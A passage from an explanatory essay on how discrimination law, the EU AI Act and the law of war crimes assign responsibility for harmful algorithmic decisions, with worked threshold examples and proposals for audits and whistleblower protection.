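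The claimant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove there was none. European judges have adapted this rule to cases where the employer has all the information. In Danfoss (1989), the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove it is fair. In Meister (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. An employer in Europe therefore gains less from keeping silent about how its software works.

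The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and for deciding who receives public benefits. Providers must document where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. They must examine it for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act also lets providers process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This allows them to test for bias against a group that the original data doesn't record.

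Meeting these duties would have exposed much of what went wrong in Rotterdam, from the language code that nobody understood to the 52 young people in the training data. The duties directly address unexamined bias. They do less about a system effect, because representative and accurate data can still produce unequal error rates. Article 15 does, however, require providers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning. A hostile trainer could also write false documentation. Intention matters mainly for the penalty, because authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

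The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people in Europe have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

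### The mental element of war crimes

An attack on people can breach the laws of war without being a war crime. An army must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and it can breach that duty through carelessness. Criminal guilt requires more than carelessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and its Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge.

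Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that a mistake based on an outdated record, as at Minab, falls well short of this if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school. The legal scholar Marta Bo takes a stricter view in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Failing to verify a target isn't itself a war crime, but Bo argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

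The disagreement depends partly on whether recklessness is enough. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it could be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but the wording of Article 30 makes this doubtful at the International Criminal Court. The later reports that staff ignored alerts about outdated intelligence strengthen the case for recklessness, but staff could have known that many records were old without knowing that this building was a school.

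Commanders can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes. *When Intelligence Fails* describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. That is the Rome Statute's standard for civilian superiors, but for military commanders Article 28 also includes what they "should have known", which is closer to negligence. Under either standard, a subordinate must first have committed a crime, so a commander is not responsible on this basis if everyone below them made an honest mistake.

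According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a member of the armed forces had a duty to check, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The charge covers the kind of fault reported at Minab but does not apply to civilian contractors who built or configured the software.

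If the reports about Lavender are accurate, officers approved strikes with a fixed number of civilian deaths in mind, so they knew to expect those deaths. The relevant crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A court would have to decide whether 15 or 20 deaths for one junior militant was clearly excessive and whether the officers knew it. The program's error rate would be only a small part of that decision.

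| Rule | Who must prove what | Unexamined bias | Deliberate manipulation | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Applicant proves that a protected trait was a reason | Rarely | Yes, if aimed at a protected group | Rarely |
| US disparate impact | Applicant proves cause and effect; employer proves necessity; applicant can then prove a better alternative | Yes | Yes, without proof of intent | If unjustified, or a better alternative exists |
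| EU indirect discrimination | Claimant shows facts suggesting a disadvantage; defendant proves justification | Yes | Yes, without proof of intent | If the practice is not necessary |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Authority shows that the provider neglected its duties over data | Yes | Partly, through records of the data | Very little |
| War crime of attacking civilians | Prosecutor proves intent and knowledge | No | Yes, if civilians were the intended target | No |

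Discrimination law covers only certain groups. Title VII doesn't protect political opinion as such, so if a model marked down an American job applicant for supporting Uyghur independence, the applicant would have to connect the result to ethnicity, religion or national origin. Even a deliberate political skew can therefore fall outside discrimination law.

### Matching the repair to the cause

Unexamined bias needs better labels and data. The benefits office should investigate a random sample in each district, and the hospital should predict illness instead of cost. Katyal proposes that companies adopt codes of conduct and write impact statements about what their systems may do to people. Such a statement could help an honest trainer who had never thought about how inspectors chose whom to visit, but it is of little use against a dishonest one, who can write whatever the reader wants to see.

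A system effect requires a decision about what to do with predictions that will sometimes be wrong. If *p* is the probability that a person has the trait, *B* the benefit of acting when they do and *C* the harm of acting when they don't, then acting is worthwhile only if

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose the benefit of catching a fraud is four times the harm of making an honest person answer a request for documents. The office should then send requests to people whose probability of fraud is above 20 percent. If searching an honest person's home does four times as much harm as a request, the threshold for a search is 50 percent. A flag with a 40 percent chance of being right would therefore justify a request but not a search. Someone who thought killing an innocent person was 20 times as bad as missing a militant would need a probability above 95 percent to justify an attack, before counting harm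 to anyone else in the building. Where the available information can't meet the threshold, the office should not act on predictions. It can inspect at random or wait for specific evidence about a person.

The office needs controls on people to guard against manipulation. It should keep a permanent record of every change to the data and the reason for it. The person who wants more investigations in B should not be able to edit the training file, and whoever approves the finished system should not report to that person. Outsiders need access to the original files as well as the training file. The Workday rulings suggest that the law or the contract has to provide this access, since a court may not grant it later.

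If the office doesn't know the cause, it can start with a repair that is also a test. Suppose an outside auditor draws 400 claimants at random from each district and the office investigates all of them. If 5 percent of claimants in both districts commit fraud, each sample will contain about 20 cases of fraud, and the office can replace the old file with the new results, whatever skewed the old one. If the samples contain about 10 cases in A and 30 in B, the difference is probably real, and the office has to choose a threshold or give up prediction. The samples use two-fifths of a year's investigations and subject about 760 honest people to investigation, though the old system would have investigated 1,900 honest people in a full year.

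The sample can't show why the old file was wrong, but people who saw what happened may know. Katyal also argues for protecting whistleblowers. Her example is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements by disclosing how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. An engineer who was told to delete B's cleared cases may be the only witness who can explain why, and is unlikely to come forward if a similar agreement covers the deletion.
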